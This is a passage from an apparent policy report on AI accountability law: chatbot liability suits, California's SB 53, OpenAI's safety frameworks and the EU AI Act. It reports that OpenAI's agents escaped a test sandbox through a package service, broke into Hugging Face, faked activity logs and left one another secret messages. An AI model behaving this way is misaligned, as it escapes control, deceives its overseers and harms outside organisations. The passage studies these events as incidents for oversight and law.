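
On 3 February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' suit with 11 others in San Francisco. Five of the first eight cases were about the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares everyone from arguing the same points in each case and prevents contradictory rulings. But it also delayed the Raines, who had sued first, because the order paused all the cases until a new judge took over and barred discovery motions in the meantime.

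That judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 cases by 1 December 2026, some of them also against Microsoft. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers had told him to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could go on for years. There appears to be no trial date.

Other courts are also considering OpenAI's conduct. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide while a state court handled a case over his killing of his mother, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on 14 October.

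Evaluations could matter more in the states' cases than in the Raines'. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that it hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and Iowa has added a count about how the company tested autonomous agents. A court can judge a safety claim by comparing it with what the company's own tests had found when it made the claim, without having to reconstruct one user's state of mind.

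### Why cases settle

Most civil cases never reach a verdict, usually because the parties settle. Suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $10 million at trial, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family can expect to gain 0.4 × $10 million − $1 million, or $3 million. The company can expect to lose 0.4 × $10 million + $1 million, or $5 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. If a trial would also make public damaging test results that would lead to other claims worth $6 million, the company should be willing to pay up to $11 million.

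So the more damaging the evidence, the more a company will pay to keep it out of open court. The family may have good reasons to settle, such as certainty and not having to hear strangers argue about their child. But the company usually admits nothing, and documents from discovery often stay confidential. In Bovens's terms, the company has informed its opponent, perhaps in great detail, and has suffered a consequence, but the public hears little of the explanation and the court never passes judgement.

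Coordination may weaken this incentive a little, because a company that settles with one family in San Francisco still faces the other 32, whose lawyers are pursuing much of the same evidence. But the company can settle with all of them, and governments settle too, as state attorneys general did with Meta in August 2026.

### Courts as the main forum

There is a good case for relying on courts. They could apply negligence law to a chatbot without waiting for a legislature to write new rules. They can compel evidence from companies at any point in the chain, including contracts that reveal who else was involved, and so push back the accountability horizon. The opposing party also has a strong incentive to ask difficult questions, which the agency that enforced New York's audit law lacked.

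But lawsuits are slow, which is a serious drawback. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about one wrong answer. Delay also favours a company that can keep selling while it defends itself. By the time a jury hears the Raines' case, OpenAI will have replaced the software at issue several times, so an order to change it may achieve little.

Moffatt's case cost only C$125 in fees because the facts were simple and the tribunal did not expect lawyers. The San Francisco plaintiffs' lawyers expect to search terabytes of data and question many company employees and experts. Lawyers paid with a share of the winnings need large damages to make such cases worthwhile. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers and cost each of them C$650, they would lose C$650,000 in total, but few would sue.

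People also have to know they were harmed before they can sue. Moffatt had a screenshot, but an applicant rejected by a program usually gets a short email with no explanation, and Mobley inferred a pattern only after more than 100 applications. State attorneys general can partly solve this problem because they don't need an injured client, though they have many other responsibilities and choose their targets partly for political reasons.

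A larger gap is that injury suits begin after someone is hurt, and a single accident with a very capable model could do more damage than its developer could pay for. If a test before release shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, nobody can sue yet because nobody has been hurt. Only a law that applies before the harm can require the developer to disclose the result.

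## Safety tests of frontier models under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report certain incidents to the state. The law builds on tests that developers were already running on their own models. In its first year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it several times. That year, OpenAI's models also hacked another company, and the state said OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

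### How a developer tests its own model

A developer first decides which dangers to look for. OpenAI's main policy on dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets thresholds called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model could help people do significant damage by hacking, while a Critical one can carry out advanced attacks by itself.

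The developer then runs dangerous-capability tests, which give the model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer. Released models have safety filters that block many of these tasks, so testers often switch the filters off. Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 hacking tasks with the filters on and 60 with them off. Most customers will get the version that solves 5, but someone who gets round the filters or steals the model could use it to solve 60. The 60 is a minimum, because the model might solve more tasks with better tools or more time.

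Someone still has to judge whether 60 out of 100 amounts to High. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group helps make these judgements. If a model reaches a threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document describing the tests, results and safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as High in biology and below High in self-improvement. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold but, as a cautious developer should, it applied its cybersecurity safeguards because it suspected the model might have.

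But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, judged the results, set the release date and wrote the card. Nobody outside the company had to approve the release. A developer also chooses what to compare a new model with. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That can be true of a model that is still very dangerous, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

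### What outside evaluators may look at

Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, also test frontier models, but only the developer can give them the access they need. One of the most revealing outside reports of 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, came from an investigation after something had gone wrong.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well these models could hack. OpenAI switched off the safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have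 the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI publicly connected the attack to its test five days later.

OpenAI then let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that the AI agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

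These findings were far more specific than anything the state had made public. But OpenAI had limited the investigation to activity in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At its request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

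The report therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than the conduct of the people in charge of them. The hospital in the triage example likewise sent its inspectorate twelve pages about the software. The researchers probably had little choice, since they needed OpenAI's permission to write a report at all. An evaluator that hopes for access to the next model also has a reason not to press the developer too hard.

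SB 53 does little to strengthen the evaluators' position. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, and must state with each release how far they were involved. It need not use any, or publish their conclusions separately. If the company makes an outside test part of its own risk assessment, it must summarise the result, but it writes the summary. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. (Several companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors.)

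### What the law requires

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. These are their main duties:

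| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it at least yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | By the time of release |
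| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Warn a suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

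A system card can serve as the release report. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The suicide and hiring cases in the courts are far outside this definition.

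SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but face no fine for violating them. Unlike New York City's hiring law, SB 53 has no provision that counts each day as a new violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. By comparison, Cruise paid its federal regulator $1.5 million over two incomplete crash reports.

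Employees can tell the Attorney General what a company has left out. The law protects "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

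In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection under SB 53. Suppose an engineer who builds data pipelines notices that agents are faking their logs. She isn't a covered employee because she has no responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law. But much dangerous conduct by AI developers is legal, and SB 53 protects only covered employees for reporting it.

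### A promise that the company writes itself

Before 2026, a developer could usually abandon its safety policy without breaking any law written for AI. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a broken promise can now lead to a fine. However, the law lists only the topics the framework must address, such as how the company sets thresholds and secures its models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

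Suppose two developers release equally capable models without having an outside laboratory test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The first had promised not to release any model without this test, while the second had promised to "consider outside testing where appropriate". The Attorney General can sue the first developer for up to $1 million but probably has no case against the second, though the public faces the same risk from both models.

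A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend vague promises. A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification in time. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. SB 53 did not prevent these changes, but it may not have caused them either, since competition would also explain them.

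Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of letting companies design their own precautions. Ziosi argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be useless or harmful, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. Under SB 53, the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their precautions and publish the evidence behind them, and the state verifies their claims. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

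This is a reasonable first step, but the state receives much more information than it has the means to verify. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries, to review the incident reports, but gives it no power to inspect a company or test its models. Ziosi also thinks California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

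### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within weeks. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

The disputed clause concerned safeguards against a model going rogue, for example by deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the clause as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

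OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only when a High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

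OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that soon loses track of what it is doing is less able to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI had written the clause and could have amended it before the release. Instead, it explained the clause in the same document that announced how it had applied it. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification if this explanation was a material change, but not if it was only a clarification.

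Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first on public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

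OpenAI handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't show that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, but it assumed the model had and applied the relevant safeguards. It also couldn't measure long-range autonomy properly, but it concluded that the model lacked this ability and didn't need the further safeguards. Its tests may have justified this, but an outsider can't check an internal committee's judgement from a system card.

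A court would have to decide what the clause meant. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI if it wrongly said it had complied, but it does not cover the separate offence of failing to follow the framework.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them. It appears to have taken no public action over the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation since. Investigators have good reasons for secrecy, but only the Attorney General can bring a case for the penalty, so the central question about the law has not been answered: how to read a promise that a company has worded badly.

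### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the new law. It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category, with corresponding precautions.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI released Astra without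 publishing the loss-of-control assessment it had promised, even though its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That is a weak answer to this allegation, because a promise to assign a tier is specific and anyone can check the system card for one. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies can choose whatever rules they like, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

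The Midas Project, a small non-profit, could raise both complaints because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The law works rather well at this stage. The group can compare OpenAI's promises with its releases, but it cannot require OpenAI to answer.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury;
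- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. That exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it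 wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the attack was far from causing mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research published their findings, the most important public evidence, later that month, after the state had reached its conclusion. The faked logs and secret messages make the case for deception considerably stronger than it was at the hearing. The fact that seven hundred agents attacked a company without orders also seems to be evidence of greater risk, though a court could still find that the risk fell short of the law's definition.

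The basic fault in the definition is that SB 53 requires a developer to report this kind of event only if its seriousness is already established. As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reports should help officials work out how serious an event was. By contrast, the federal order that covered Cruise required a report whenever a crash met simple criteria, such as an injury to a pedestrian.

Even a compulsory report would have contained little information. The form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

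There are no public figures on how many reports, if any, developers filed in 2026. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, but these may include only anonymised and aggregated information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

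Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes that the bill would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so, and no one can now test the claim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI also considered the current law too weak and wanted a tougher version, though it had once opposed the law.

### The Attorney General's older laws

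California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September. He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its heading two bodies of law much older than SB 53, unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers all kinds of unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion.

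Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant oversight, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. He also says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the investigation has uncovered dozens of events that the public would not have learned about from SB 53's incident reports.

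According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations. The lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, so a judge can now decide what OpenAI must hand over, including evidence about the decisions that METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine.

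In November four non-profits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are asking for a court order, not SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can recover.

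### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. It would also create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, starting in 2027. The shorter deadline and the specialist office improve on SB 53. However, Arnold and Llerena found that both laws, and a similar one passed in Illinois (SB 315), define critical safety incidents identically. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore go unreported in all three states.

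Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding SB 53.

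Many companies, and some legislators, would prefer a single national rule to a different one in each state. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that regulation should be federal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and warned that Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while a working federal system would take years to build, leaving a gap between the old rules and the new. The government would also develop the missing evaluation methods with the companies it was evaluating, which is the dependence that Metcalf and colleagues warned about.

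A federal law could override SB 53, and the effect would depend largely on its wording. If Congress cancelled only state rules written specifically for AI, SB 53 would no longer apply, but Bonta might still be able to pursue OpenAI under the unfair competition law. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of the state's.

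## The European Union's AI Act: evaluation duties backed by fines

The European Union's AI Act goes further than SB 53 by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, test the most powerful models and impose much larger fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had demanded information from more than 30 companies and announced no fines.

The act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for "high-risk" systems, which influence decisions about matters like jobs, loans and policing. Developers of general-purpose models already have to comply with the first set. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a month earlier the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later.

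### What the developer of a powerful model must do

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, then requires the developer to do four things:

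- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

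Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but that developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect. In July 2025 only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

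Article 55 does not say which tests to run or which results should stop a release. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept, tests each model against it and normally sends the AI Office a report before release. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

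Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests, and more detailed ones.

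Like SB 53, the code leaves a company to decide much of what it promises. But in the EU, the full reports go to a regulator that can demand more, while the public may see only summaries. The Midas Project, which found gaps between OpenAI's published framework and its releases, would have less information to use under European rules alone.

### From a request to a recall

The AI Office enforces these rules on the Commission's behalf, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its authority over general-purpose models as exclusive. The Commission has four main powers:

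| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
| 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the same maximum applies if it refuses access to a model or gives a misleading answer to a formal request.

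Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This arrangement meets all seven of Bovens's conditions for accountability.

A case can also end without a verdict. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This may make a model safer sooner than a long dispute would. But as with a settled lawsuit, the public may never learn whether the developer broke the law.

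### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly those not already in informal contact with the Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

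OpenAI reported its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, although California officials said SB 53 did not require a report. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no minimum amount of damage. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

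In May, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission said on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the report was about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

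On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report on this. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, which the law's wording allows. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. Its reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the developer still decides first whether an incident is serious, and the AI Office can challenge that decision only if it learns of the incident another way. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in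 *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how.

The Commission became more forceful in the autumn. On the day the RubyGems findings came out, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, and unlike METR and Redwood Research, it can back its questions with a fine.

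Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that come from a model's development, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to some models used only inside a company, such as those that affect the rights of people in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The act would probably be hardest to apply to an attack by unreleased models alone, even though developers test such models with their safety filters off.

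### Who may assess a high-risk system

The act distinguishes the provider of a high-risk system, which builds it or has it built and puts its name on it, from the deployer. Under Article 43, providers of most systems for the uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, may assess their own compliance. They check their documents and procedures against the act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

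An approved outside body must assess an AI system in two main situations. The first is when the system is biometric, such as face recognition, and its provider has not fully applied official European standards, perhaps because none exist. The second is when the AI is in a product, such as a medical device, whose safety law already requires an outside assessor. A hiring program can therefore go on sale in Paris without the independent audit that New York requires. But its provider must do much more than calculate impact ratios. It must manage the program's risks, examine the training data for bias, and design the program so that people can oversee it.

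The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed all this. The rules for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to a competitor that launched one a month later.

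### A bank and somebody else's model

Suppose a bank builds a system that reads applicants' account statements and scores their applications for personal loans. A loan officer sees the score and decides. The system runs on a general-purpose model that the bank rents from a developer. Because the bank both built the system and uses it, it is provider and deployer at once. It has also adjusted the model using its past loans, but the Commission treats a company that does this as the provider of a new general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. Once the high-risk rules apply, the main duties will be these:

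| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents | Developer | AI Office | 55 |
| Describe the model's capabilities and limits | Developer | Bank | 53 |
| Assess the credit system before using it | Bank | Bank's own files, open to the authorities | 43 |
| Assess how it may affect applicants' fundamental rights | Bank | National authority | 27 |
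| Oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it | Bank | Bank's staff and applicants | 26 |
| Report serious incidents involving the credit system | Bank | National authority | 73 |
| Explain a decision on request | Bank | Applicant | 86 |

In March the developer updates the model. The bank then refuses 35% of applicants from one poor district, up from 20%, although people there repay their loans as reliably as before.

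The developer tested the update thoroughly for hacking and weapons risks but not for fairness in lending, and sent the results to the AI Office. The bank received a description of the model. Article 53 requires this description to be good enough for a customer to understand what the model can and cannot do, but it doesn't have to contain the test results. Each loan officer sees one score at a time, so none of them notices the pattern. The bank's risk managers could find it by comparing districts before and after the update, if they know when it happened.

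If they do find it, the bank may have to report it within 15 days. The Commission's draft guidance lists credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places as an example of a reportable harm if it happens on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The bank would normally report to the national financial supervisor, which has to notify the Commission. Someone at the Commission would then have to connect a lending problem in one country with an update to a model used across Europe.

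The bank can also complain about the developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to companies that build on a model and think its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. But the developer may have obeyed all three articles, since unfair lending at one bank is not a systemic risk. The bank would then have to answer for the effects of a change it didn't make and perhaps didn't know about. This is partly fair, because the bank chose to let a model it doesn't control influence its lending and could have retested the system after each update.

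### What the refused applicant can do

An applicant from that district can complain under Article 85 to the authority that supervises the bank's system. The act requires authorities to take complaints into account but does not entitle the applicant to a decision or compensation. The AI Office has its own complaint tool, but it covers only systems the Office supervises, mostly those whose provider also built the underlying model. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the single contact point for enforcement.

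The applicant can also ask for an explanation under Article 86, which entitles people to a clear account of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them and of the decision's main elements. This right is tied to the high-risk rules, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027. Data protection law already offers a similar right. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach such a decision. These rulings should stop a bank from avoiding questions just because an officer approved each score. But an explanation of one refusal may not reveal that the bank also refused many of the applicant's neighbours.

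Suing is harder than it would have been under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The applicant could have used both rules against the bank. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

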